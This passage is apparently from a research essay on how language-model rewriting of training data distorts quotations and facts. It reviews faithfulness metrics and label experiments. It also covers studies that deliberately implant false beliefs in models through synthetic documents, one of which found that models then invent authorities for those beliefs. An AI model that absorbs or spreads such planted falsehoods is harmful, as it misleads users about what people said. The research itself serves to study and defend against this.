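The first word of the line is clearly "everything", but the end is harder to restore. In the book, the Scarecrow explains that everything is green here, while blue was the favourite colour of the Munchkins. The scan has lost both colours. A language model asked to repair the line will probably write "blue", because the book is famous and the model's training data almost certainly include clean copies. If an unpublished letter had the same kind of gap, the model could rely only on patterns in what people usually write, and it might produce a natural sentence with the wrong colour.

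A documentary transcriber who can't read a word types a code in its place. A developer can ask a model to do the same, but a prompt that requests clean, fluent text makes the model more likely to fill in a word instead.

Newer systems skip the garbled text and use a model to transcribe the page image directly. Levine and colleagues found these systems more accurate than older OCR overall, but prone to insert modern facts into the pre-1931 text. This is probably because the model predicts each word from both the image and patterns in its training text, most of which is recent. Where the print is faint, those patterns have more influence.

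They don't report how often this happens. Even a low rate would be serious for talkie, because the model is only interesting if it knows nothing about later events. They are now developing their own OCR system for historical text.

Text that a model invents is harder to detect than text it garbles. Readers can tell from nonsense characters that something is wrong with the scan, but an invented clause looks like clean print, and nobody can distinguish it from the author's words without the scanned image.

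Modern text also gets into collections of old documents in ordinary ways, for example when a publisher reprints a Victorian book with a new introduction and footnotes, or a library records the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for such anachronisms but missed some, and an earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and name some of the laws he signed.

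### Rewriting harmful pages to make them safe

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrite many hateful or dangerous web pages instead of deleting them, so that a model can still learn about their subjects. Their classifiers rate each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, then rewrites the pages rated 1 to 3 as educational material. Pages rated 4 or 5 become the basis for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

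Ratings from 1 to 3 cover much ordinary writing. A page can get a 1 for the word "damn" and a 2 for a brief, indirect mention of political or religious beliefs. Maini and colleagues also use the higher of two classifiers' ratings, because they would rather flag a safe page than miss an unsafe one. The mill owner's letter about the strike could well fall in this range.

The twelve prompts instruct the model to write for middle-school pupils. The program picks one at random for each page, so the same source could become a podcast, a textbook chapter, a talk or a conversation between friends. Most of the prompts require the model to keep all the central ideas, rephrase anything harmful and make every sentence safe when read on its own.

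Those rules conflict whenever the harmful words are the evidence. A history page that quotes a racist speech is useful partly because it gives the speaker's exact words. The quotation isn't safe when read alone, so a rewriter that follows the last rule has to soften it or describe it instead of quoting it.

The developers' first prompts produced text that skipped critical details, so they revised the wording many times, sometimes asking a stronger model what information a rewrite had left out. The finished dataset, SafeWeb, contains more than 100 billion tokens.

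#### The Duluth postcard

The paper's main example begins with a photo website's caption, which identifies the image as a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States.

In the rewrite, a child tells a parent about a picture of an old postcard showing "some people hanging from trees" and asks what was happening. The parent calls it a sad reminder of a time when people in their country did very hurtful things to others, uses the word "lynchings", and links them to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

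The paper prints only the opening of the conversation, so later parts may restore some details. The printed part leaves out Duluth, Minnesota and the number of victims, and changes 1920 to "a long time ago". It also omits the souvenir trade, perhaps the most disturbing fact in the caption. The caption stated that the victims were Black, but the reader must now guess this from the parent's general remark about racism.

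The rewrite added the trees. The caption doesn't mention what the men were hanging from, and the mob used a lamppost in the middle of the city. The model apparently filled in the usual image of a lynching. This changes the history, because a crowd in a northern city killed these men on a lit street, and "trees" moves the killing to a more rural and more familiar setting.

The conversation introduces the subject to a child quite well, but a model trained on it would learn almost nothing about what happened in Duluth.

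#### How much safer the rewriting made the model

The paper's headline result is a fall in the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, from 38.8% to 8.4%. All of the project's measures contributed to this, including warning labels that the developers inserted into unsafe training text. To separate the effects, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on progressively richer data, gave each some further training on school mathematics, and then tested it:

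| Training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts as well | 20.0% |

Rewriting therefore accounts for a modest improvement of about five percentage points over ordinary web pages. Rewriting also did better than deletion, which left the model more compliant than before. Maini and colleagues argue that a model has to be trained on harmful material in some form to learn how to respond to it. The comparison doesn't show that the material has to be vague about places, dates and victims, and a conversation that named Duluth and the lamppost could teach the same moral lesson.

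### What happens to the originals

To check a rewrite, an outsider has to find its source. All four projects started from public collections of web pages. FinePhrase and SafeWeb used FineWeb or its educational subset, and the others used two versions of DCLM. Hugging Face published all of FinePhrase with its prompts and code. Maini and colleagues published SafeWeb and their prompts, and Yu and Xiong published the code for both of their methods. ReWire's developers released only some of their rewrites and did not release the code.

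Having both collections doesn't give a reader matched pairs of originals and rewrites. The papers print the two side by side for only a handful of examples. Without the matching original, a reader of the Gallipoli rewrite would have no reason to suspect that the original said "deaths" where the rewrite says "casualties".

Rewriting also tends to remove a page's own information about its origin. The prompt in *RePro* instructs the model to delete navigation menus, generic footers and irrelevant links. This is reasonable, but the Gallipoli page's web address was among the clutter at the bottom and was deleted too. In another example, the rewriter removed a journal article's identifying number from a page containing its abstract. If the developer has not stored such details in the metadata, the rewrite has no link to its source.

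The training set may or may not include the original pages along with the rewrites. SynPro keeps every original page and adds the rewrites. With *RePro*, 63.5% of the selected rewrites came from pages that had failed the quality filter, and the model is trained only on the rewritten versions of those pages.

### How developers measure faithfulness

Because no one can read billions of rewrites, developers rely on programs to compare each one with its source. The most common measure is BERTScore. A language model first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The program then looks for the closest match to each token in the other text. For a source with tokens x₁ to xₙ and a rewrite with tokens y₁ to yₘ:

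precision P = (1/m) × the sum, over all yⱼ, of its highest similarity to any xᵢ

recall R = (1/n) × the sum, over all xᵢ, of its highest similarity to any yⱼ

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

Additions tend to lower precision, and omissions tend to lower recall. A perfect copy scores 1. *RePro* sets the pass mark for paraphrases at 0.65, as do Yu and Xiong, because about two thirds of the rewrites from an untrained model reached it. A rewrite that scores 0.66 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.99.

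An average over tokens is poor at detecting small changes with large consequences. The two printed versions of Washington's apology, "I can not say that I am sorry for it" and "I can only say that I am sorry for it", differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Suppose the letter has 200 tokens, 199 of them match perfectly, and the similarity between "not" and "only" is 0.5. The precision and recall are then both 199.5/200, so the BERTScore is 0.9975, which would indicate a nearly perfect copy. The real figure would be a little lower, since changing one word slightly alters the vectors of its neighbours.

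Raising the pass mark would not help. The trained rewriters average about 0.75, because ordinary rewording lowers the score much more than a missing "not" does. A pass mark high enough to catch the reversed apology would reject almost every accurate paraphrase. So would one high enough to catch a changed name or date, which affects only a few tokens.

Quotations make the problem worse, because even a close paraphrase is an error inside quotation marks. The measure can't treat quoted text differently from the rest of the page, where a good paraphrase should score well. A program could easily check that every quoted phrase and number in the source appears unchanged in the rewrite, but neither project includes such a check among its rewards.

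Embedding similarity is coarser still, because it compares one vector for the whole document with one vector for the source. Yu and Xiong found an average similarity of 0.94 for SynPro's paraphrases, which is good evidence that they stay on the subject but little evidence that they preserve whether a particular person opposed or supported the strike.

For a separate check of layout, *RePro* tells the judging model to ignore meaning and consider only the format. One example it gives of a correct result is a small data record in which the name "Alice" has become "A."

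#### Judges and key points

A language model that reads both texts can in principle catch changes that an average misses. *RePro* tested rewriters on 30,000 pages, using a program to list the key points of each original and check whether the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. The *RePro* method preserved about 95% of the points, more than WRAP or ReWire. The test doesn't check for additions, so a rewrite that keeps every key point and adds three invented claims gets full marks. It can also miss changes to a quotation, because the exact wording may not count as a key point.

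Conversions into questions and answers need a judge, because their form is so unlike the source. For SynPro, Yu and Xiong had one of Google's Gemini models label 10,000 examples and then trained a small model to imitate the labels, which it did with 95% accuracy. They tested three versions of the rewriter on 1,000 documents that none of them had seen in training:

| Rewriter (one billion parameters) | Faithful conversions |
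|---|---|
| Untrained for this task | 34.8% |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% |
| Trained with it | 96.1% |

The untrained rewriter gave an answer that was wrong or unsupported by the source in 57.0% of its conversions. In about another 8%, the question was off topic. An unsupported answer may still be true if the model learned it from other text, but attributing it to the page would be wrong.

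These rates come from one very small model doing one task, and larger models may make far fewer such errors. SmolLM2, the model of similar size that wrote FinePhrase, might also do better or worse, since its developers had trained it on rewriting exercises. Still, the experiment shows that a model asked to work from a text may not do so, and that targeted training can help a great deal.

The 96.1% also calls for some caution. The judge that graded the test had also supplied the reward during training, so the rewriter was trained to score well with that judge. If the judge tends to miss wrong dates, for example, training would not discourage the rewriter from producing them.

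Yu and Xiong therefore added an independent check, which compares the names in each conversion with those in its source. More than 80% of the names matched in 76% of SynPro's conversions, compared with 62% of the untrained model's, a much smaller improvement than the judge found. In the other 24% of SynPro's conversions, at least one name in five had no match. Some of these mismatches will be harmless, such as a surname in place of a full name, but the smaller improvement on this check suggests that the judge's figure overstates how well SynPro preserves who did what.

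### Five kinds of error

The mistakes in these examples fall into five kinds, which often overlap. A changed date, for instance, is an omission and an insertion at once. Suppose that a newspaper of 1911 printed this sentence: *The mill owner writes that the strike of 400 weavers is "a wicked folly".*

| Error | The sentence after rewriting | What a reader would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The mill owner writes that the strike is "a wicked folly". | Nothing, but the size of the strike is lost |
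| Insertion | The mill owner writes that the strike of 400 weavers over unpaid wages is "a wicked folly". | The cause, which the newspaper did not give |
| Modernization | The mill owner writes that the industrial action by 400 textile employees is "a wicked folly". | How people in 1911 described a strike |
| Lost attribution | The strike of 400 weavers is a wicked folly. | Whose opinion this is |
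| Reworded quotation | The mill owner writes that the strike of 400 weavers is "a serious mistake". | What the mill owner wrote |

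## How altered text can change what a model believes people said

If a model is trained on a copy of the mill owner's letter in which "a wicked folly" has been changed to "a serious mistake", it may misquote him. How likely this is depends on how firmly models retain what they learn in training, and on how many other texts contradict the altered one.

### Three tests of belief

A model may repeat a claim when asked about it directly but ignore it otherwise. Safety researchers sometimes implant false facts in models on purpose and need to know whether the models believe them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard, which they call belief depth, and measured it in three ways.

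One test is whether the model uses the false claim in related tasks without a reminder. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) should write the wrong figure into the software for a smart oven. It should also allow for the extra heat when it estimates what a bakery spends on maintenance. Another test is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using the numbers the model computes as it reads them. If the belief is deep, the probe should classify the implanted falsehood as true.

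A model that believed the altered letter would describe the mill owner as a mild critic of the strike in an essay on labour history. It would defend the quotation "a serious mistake" when a user doubted it, and a probe would classify the false quotation as true. "Belief" here means no more than this. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) reused these three measures in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* and say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does.

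For each of 24 false facts, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, all set in a world where the fact is true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat assistant from Meta, on the mixture, one fact at a time. The results depended heavily on how plausible the falsehood was:

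| Kind of falsehood | Example | How the belief held up |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Firm; a stricter probe detected none |
| Conceivable earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Firm; the stricter probe missed three out of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly firm, but the stricter probe detected them |
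| Plain contradictions of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile under challenge, and the stricter probe detected them |

For the stricter probe, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for any pattern that separated the false ones from true statements. Where they found none, the falsehood was indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, at least with a probe this simple.

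Johnson did join LIV Golf, a breakaway league with Saudi funding, in 2022. The implanted claim reverses a decision he made publicly, so it comes close to misreporting what he said. A model that accepts such a claim may also add false details to it. Sutradhar and Roger's models, trained on similar documents, invented authorities to support their false facts and described the true account as outdated. An invented authority is a further misattribution that appears nowhere in the corpus.

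Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with six facts on Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers, and found that longer reasoning made almost no difference to the implanted beliefs. In one transcript, the model writes that 350°F is common advice for cakes, then settles on 450°F anyway.

The beliefs were not always consistent. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but labeled it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Someone who asks such a model about a quotation could get different answers depending on how they phrase the question.

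Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the same effect with fewer resources by stating the false fact in the model's instructions. After training on about ten thousand facts, their model acted on new ones in 86% of simple questions, up from 9%. When challenged, however, a model trained on documents about the particular fact was still less likely to give it up. A user can probably argue a model out of a claim from the conversation more easily than one from its training.

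### From 40,000 documents to one letter

Ordinary rewriting produces far less concentrated errors than Slocum and colleagues' experiment, in which half the documents supported the same false claim and the model saw them after all its other training. Even so, the model usually came to believe the claim only with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. A rewriter's mistakes are scattered over perhaps a billion pages, and the mill owner's letter may be on only one of them. The experiment shows what a large amount of false text can do, but not whether one altered letter would have any effect.

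Some evidence suggests that text a model sees only a few times in training has little lasting effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens that included questions and answers from some standard tests. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, while 144 repetitions raised it by 19. A letter that appears once will probably have little effect too, although test questions are not quotations.

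But the genuine wording would fade in the same way, and this matters most for obscure people. The documents about Johnson had to outweigh years of accurate sports reporting, but if the corpus contains only the altered copy of the mill owner's letter, that copy has nothing to outweigh. Slocum and colleagues found that the more probable a model considered a falsehood before training, the more likely it was to believe the falsehood afterward. A mill owner would quite probably have called a strike "a serious mistake."

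They also tested which features of the documents mattered. Documents that agreed with one another and stated the claim directly produced much stronger belief than the first, sloppier drafts. Realistic detail mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had little effect. If agreement matters most, a rewriter that always makes the same mistake is more dangerous than one whose mistakes vary.

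### Random errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this difference on small models. He trained them from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others they all followed a single false rule. He then calculated how much of the model's probability went to the correct solution:

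share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P over all the possible wrong solutions]

We use the sum because comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time can mislead. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.3 and each of three wrong ones 0.1. The correct solution is three times as likely as any single wrong one, but it has only 50% of the four solutions' total probability, so the model has no overall preference for the truth.

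In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a share of 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one consistent false rule. The second figure amounts to no preference. It is slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Larger models of up to three billion parameters gave similar results. Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs using one fixed scheme, so that every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of both versions preferred the genuine paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

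The models favoured the error in 72% of pairs when consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by three to two, and in 90% when the ratio was four to one.

These models are tiny by current standards, and they did slightly favor the truth over one false rule of a different design. Even the modest 59% may not carry over to quotations. A correct solution follows from the problem, so a model that has learned some arithmetic can predict it. But a model can't work out from the surrounding text that an angry man in 1911 chose "wicked folly". A rewriter's plainer phrase may even be easier to predict than the original, because it is more common in the rest of the corpus.

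Rewriters seem to make consistent changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. They represented each essay as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' own revisions had moved the essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, and all three models moved them in the same direction, even when told to make only minimal edits. Using several companies' models as rewriters may therefore protect less against consistent changes in meaning than it appears to.

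### Counting witnesses

An editor who finds five copies of a letter asks whether the copyists worked separately, because five people are much less likely to make the same mistake independently than to copy it from a shared source. The same reasoning applies to a corpus, and an example with invented numbers shows how much difference it can make.

Suppose that five documents quote the same sentence and that rewriting corrupts the quotation in each with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least three of the five are corrupt is

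10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

The three terms are for exactly three, four and five corrupt copies. If one rewriter habitually makes the same change everywhere, either all five copies are corrupt or none are, and the probability that at least three are corrupt is 0.1. In an intermediate case, the rewriter could make the same change in all five with probability 0.05 and otherwise corrupt each copy independently with probability 0.053, which keeps the total risk for any one copy at 0.1.

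| Copies of the quotation | Probability that most are corrupt |
|---|---|
| Five, with independent errors | 0.009 |
| Five, with about half the risk shared | 0.051 |
| Five, with the same change in all | 0.1 |
| One | 0.1 |

When only half the risk is shared, the bad outcome is about six times as likely. If the rewriter is fully consistent, a person quoted in five newspapers is no safer than a person quoted in one.

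These figures are only a rough guide to what a model would learn, because training is not a majority vote. They probably overstate the danger of independent errors, because separate mistakes tend to differ. If three copies each have a different wrong phrase and two have the right one, the right one is still the most common.

A developer who converts one document into other forms, as SynPro and FinePhrase do, can also make a single source look like several independent ones. For example, a model might repair the scan of the 1911 newspaper and wrongly render the mill owner's phrase as "a serious mistake". If the developer then makes a tutorial, a list of questions and three paraphrases from the repaired page, the corpus gains five texts that repeat the error. Software that removes duplicates looks for nearly identical wording, so it could easily keep all five. The model would then train on every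 token of each, whereas an editor would trace all five to one page and count them as a single source.

A false claim may influence a model more when it appears in varied documents. Slocum and colleagues compared 40,000 paraphrases of one text with 40,000 documents of many kinds, all asserting the same false claim. Both sets worked about equally well when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but the varied documents were much better at getting it to use the claim in other contexts. So a tutorial and a list of questions might embed an altered quotation more deeply than two more copies of the letter, although nobody seems to have tested this with so few documents.

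### How well models know who said what

Models often fail to identify who wrote a quotation, even when nobody has deliberately altered it. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to name the author of each quotation in AttriBench, a test they built from published quotations of 5 to 30 words. The strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the correct author about 25% to 27% of the time on one of the test's two datasets and 21% to 23% on the other. More than half of the models scored below 10%.

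These scores are probably lower than a user would see in practice. The researchers turned reasoning off in every model but one, which they set to its lowest reasoning level, and newer models have since come out. They also matched each author in one racial or gender group with authors in the other groups who had about as many Google results, so the test has fewer very famous names than an ordinary book of quotations.

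Accuracy rose steadily with fame in all the models. Even among similarly famous authors, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about ten points better on white men than on any other group in the first dataset. Fame presumably helps because a famous person's words appear with their name in more documents. Those documents would also reduce the effect of one altered copy on a model. The people whom models already identify least accurately therefore have the least protection against a rewriter's mistakes.

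A model may also leave out an author it could have named. When Berman and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 only for the context in which a quotation was written, it mentioned no author for 47% to 64% of the quotations in the first dataset, depending on the group. When the prompt included the author's name, the model failed to give the right name only about 4% of the time.

AttriBench tests whether a model can identify a speaker from their words. A historian who asks what the mill owner said about the strike needs the model to do the reverse, and a model could be good at one task and bad at the other. It might recognise "a wicked folly" as the mill owner's phrase, yet produce something blander when asked to quote him.

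### Four ways to misreport a person

*DirectQuote* (Zhang and Liu, 2021), a collection of quotations from news articles, distinguishes direct quotations, which give a speaker's exact words in quotation marks, from indirect and mixed ones. Rewriting can cause different errors in different kinds of quotation, and a check that catches one error may miss another.

A rewriter can attribute the wrong words to the right person, for example by putting "a serious mistake" in quotation marks under the mill owner's name when the owner used different words. Anyone with the source can catch the error by comparing the quotations, but it is almost undetectable otherwise because the speaker, the occasion and the general meaning are all correct.

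Rewriting can also attribute genuine words to the wrong person. If a newspaper names the mill owner and a union leader and then writes "he called it a wicked folly", a rewriter that replaces "he" with a name may wrongly choose the union leader. Comparing the quoted strings would not catch this error because every quoted word is genuine, so the check also has to cover who said them.

A rewrite can turn a paraphrase into a quotation. If a newspaper reports that a mill owner thought the weavers had been badly advised, the rewrite might have him say, "The weavers were badly advised," which expresses his opinion in words he didn't use. Journalists using chatbots can make the same mistake. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained invented quotations. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated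 Article*, the reporter explained that he was ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of a man's blog post in place of the man's own words. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called this a serious failure of the site's standards. The man could read the article and object, but few people will ever read a rewritten page in a training corpus.

Finally, a rewriter can soften, strengthen or modernize an opinion without quotation marks, for instance by writing that the mill owner "expressed concerns about the industrial action." This error is the hardest to define because every paraphrase changes the tone a little.

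Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured one such change, in the strength of claims. They had five models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the tasks they studied, most models were one and a half to two times as likely to increase the certainty as to reduce it, for example by changing "X may cause Y" to "X causes Y". A rewriter could therefore make a cautious witness sound confident, even while softening the mill owner's insults.

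Another language model judged these changes. It agreed with the average human judgment more closely than individual people did, but the people often disagreed with one another, so the percentages are imprecise. Telling the rewriting model to preserve certainty reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Repeated paraphrasing sometimes made it worse. With sentences from X-ray reports, one Claude model increased the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. If several developers rewrite a page in turn, its claims could become more certain in the same way.

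Abdulhai and colleagues give an example in which the argument changes too. A student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. A model told to correct only the grammar reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. Anyone who attributed the new passage to the student would misreport both her reasoning and her conclusion.

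### How to test the effect directly

No one appears to have published an experiment that alters quotations in pretraining text and then tests what the model attributes to the speakers, although the methods for one exist.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data in its original order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The researchers started from a checkpoint, replaced selected documents in the next batch of data and trained on the altered batch. Everything else stayed the same, so they could attribute differences from the original model to the replaced documents, apart from small random differences that appeared even between runs on identical data. To account for these, they repeated each run three to five times.

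They used this method to study simple facts, such as which country a town is in. Removing the documents that mentioned both the town and the country made the model less likely to learn the fact. But its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always guessed the most common answer. Much of the learning came from documents their search had missed or from earlier batches. An experiment on quotations would have the same problem, because a famous remark appears in many places and forms.

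A version for quotations could go like this:

1. Collect direct quotations with known speakers, for example from *DirectQuote*, and discard any that the checkpoint already knows. Add some by invented speakers, whose words can't occur elsewhere in the corpus.
2. Place each quotation in one, five or fifty documents of different kinds.
3. Randomly assign each quotation to one of three treatments: leave it alone, change it differently in every document, or make the same change in all of them.
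4. Train from the checkpoint several times on this data, and several times on a version in which every quotation is intact.

The main measurement would be how strongly the model prefers the altered wording when it is given the speaker and the occasion:

D = log p(altered wording | speaker, occasion) − log p(original wording | speaker, occasion)

The effect of the alteration is D after training on the altered data minus D after training on the intact data. The two wordings should have the same number of tokens, since longer strings tend to get lower probabilities. If each document was changed differently, the first term of D should use the combined probability of all the altered wordings, for the same reason that Krestnikov's share does.

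If the argument about witnesses is right, then for quotations that appear in five or fifty documents, making the same change every time should have a much larger effect than making varied changes. For quotations that appear once, the two treatments are the same, so any difference in results would be noise. If consistent changes do no more harm than varied ones even for quotations that appear in fifty documents, the argument is wrong, and developers can worry less about a rewriter that repeats the same change.

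The researchers could then apply Slocum and colleagues' tests. They could ask the model whether the speaker approved of the strike, without mentioning the quotation, or tell the model that its quotation is wrong and see whether it retracts it. Asking the model to choose the speaker of each quotation from a list of names would test whether it attributes the right words to the wrong person.

All of this could fit into a few training runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten unrelated experiments in one training run by modifying 1.8% of the data, and found that the experiments hardly affected one another. Altered quotations might interfere with one another more, because a model that sees thousands of softened opinions could learn that people in old newspapers speak mildly, and begin to soften quotations that nobody had altered. Comparison with the runs on intact data would reveal this, because the unaltered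 quotations should get the same scores in both versions if there were no interference.

The models would have to be fairly small, with one to seven billion parameters, and models of that size can recite few quotations from memory. The main measurement therefore compares the probabilities of two wordings, so the model doesn't have to produce either one.

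## Whether labels in the training text help the model tell source from revision

Someone who reads "fol[l]y" in a printed letter and knows what the brackets mean will conclude that the author wrote "foly". A model learns only to predict the next token, so a mark in its training text can affect it only by changing those predictions.

Suppose a developer writes "Edited by a language model" at the top of every rewritten page and "Original text" at the top of every other page. The model reads the label before it predicts the rest of the page, which helps because rewritten pages tend to have smoother prose and more common words. The model can learn both styles and use the label to choose between them. But this training doesn't teach the model to treat the claims on rewritten pages as doubtful. If an edited page has the mill owner calling the strike "a serious mistake", "a serious mistake" is the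 best prediction on that page, regardless of the label.

A historian's question will usually come without a label. An ideal predictor would then average over the two kinds of page:

p(answer) = p(edited) × p(answer | edited) + p(original) × p(answer | original)

If the corpus has one edited and one original copy of the letter, and the two labels are equally likely, the model should give each wording about half the time. Adding "Original text" to the question should make the model give "a wicked folly". If the corpus has only the edited copy, the label can't recover the original wording, so the developer would have to include it in the mark itself, for example by writing "a serious mistake [source text: a wicked folly]".

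### Labels as a switch

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether models can use labels to choose between competing answers. They trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, either as plain articles or with the web address, country and continent written above each article. They then tested the models on 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They asked each question twice, with a different country's labels each time. A model passed if its scores shifted toward the local answer both times.

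With one billion parameters, the model trained with labels passed 7.78% of the time, compared with 6.04% for the model trained without them. With three billion, the figures were 24.13% and 21.36%. Making the model larger therefore helped much more than labelling its training text. Even a model trained on articles without labels learns what a country's name means and can make some use of it in a question. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of the small differences between labelled and unlabelled training could be due to chance.

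The web address alone gave nearly all of the improvement in predicting news text, probably because it often reveals both the country and the newspaper. It is easy to keep, but rewriting can destroy it, as it did for the Gallipoli page in *RePro*. But when the researchers left out one continent's articles, the model predicted that continent's news less well, with or without labels.

To implant false beliefs in a model, Slocum and colleagues trained it on false documents that all began with the same short prefix, mixed with ordinary web pages that had no prefix. The model read the prefix but was not trained to predict it. Models trained without the prefix and the web pages tended to bring up the false claim in answers to loosely related questions. Models trained with both did this much less, but they believed the claim almost as firmly when asked about it directly.

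### Labels as citations

A label can also identify a document, which might let the model cite where it learned something. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

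They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite an identifier. They tested it on the other half. When the identifier followed every sentence in training, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, it cited the right document 39.8% of the time.

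Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of a document worked badly. The researchers suspect that the model then links the identifier to the document as a whole, while a question concerns a single fact. However, an identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

Training also had to include each document with its sentences in several different orders. Copying the facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose, so Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources worth citing, such as Wikipedia.

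An identifier after every sentence would suit rewritten text, because a developer could give the rewriter's additions a different identifier from the source's sentences. A historian could then follow the model's citation to a stored copy of the original. But the citations would have to be much more reliable. The software in this experiment allowed the model to produce only identifiers that existed, so every wrong citation named a real document. Quotations would also be harder to trace than these facts, because the same sentence may appear in many documents.

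### Labels as a reason to learn less

A careful reader gives less weight to a text that carries a warning. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a small effect of this kind in models. They assigned random strings of letters as aliases to most of a set of about 4,000 famous people, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

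In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag and "xyz" is an alias, along with questions and answers about the aliases. When a definition had one tag, the answers fitted the person it named, so they would describe xyz as a queen. When it had the other tag, the answers never fitted. A model could therefore predict the answers better by using the definitions with the reliable tag and ignoring the rest.

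In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, and no questions. They then asked it about the new aliases. The model answered better when the definition had the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage had rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The tags were random strings, so it must have learned the difference in the first stage. The gap was small but consistent over 20 runs. It became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size.

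One possible explanation involves gradients. A training example's gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's internal numbers to predict that example better. The researchers compared the gradient of each definition, g, with the gradient of an answer about the same person, h:

similarity = (g · h) / (|g| × |h|)

If the similarity between the gradients for a definition and its answer is positive, a small training step on the definition also makes the answer more probable. After the first stage, the average similarity was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why training produces this difference, or why the model did even better on one direct test with a tag it had never seen.

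In another version of the experiment, the tags were right only 95% of the time, and the model learned false definitions that carried the reliable tag better than true definitions that carried the unreliable one. If a developer marks rewritten pages as "verified" and most of them are accurate, the label could therefore also help the model learn the rewriter's mistakes.

#### Warnings that models ignored

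Slocum and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic documents. In documents that implanted a false fact, they replaced the people and institutions with famous ones or believable invented ones, or removed them entirely. None of these changes affected the model's belief. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so lower credibility may not be the reason.

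They then tried marks that were much more explicit than any editor's bracket:

| Mark on the false text | Effect on the model's belief |
|---|---|
| A line saying that the document is synthetic and meant to implant a falsehood | Weaker for blatant falsehoods, almost unchanged for plausible ones |
| The same line with an account of which claims are false | Much the same |
| In training conversations, an instruction to pretend that the claims are true | No belief once the instruction was gone |

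Training on a document with these warnings implanted belief in its claims, even though the model could recognise the warnings. When the researchers asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the model cited the disclaimer and classified the document as false.

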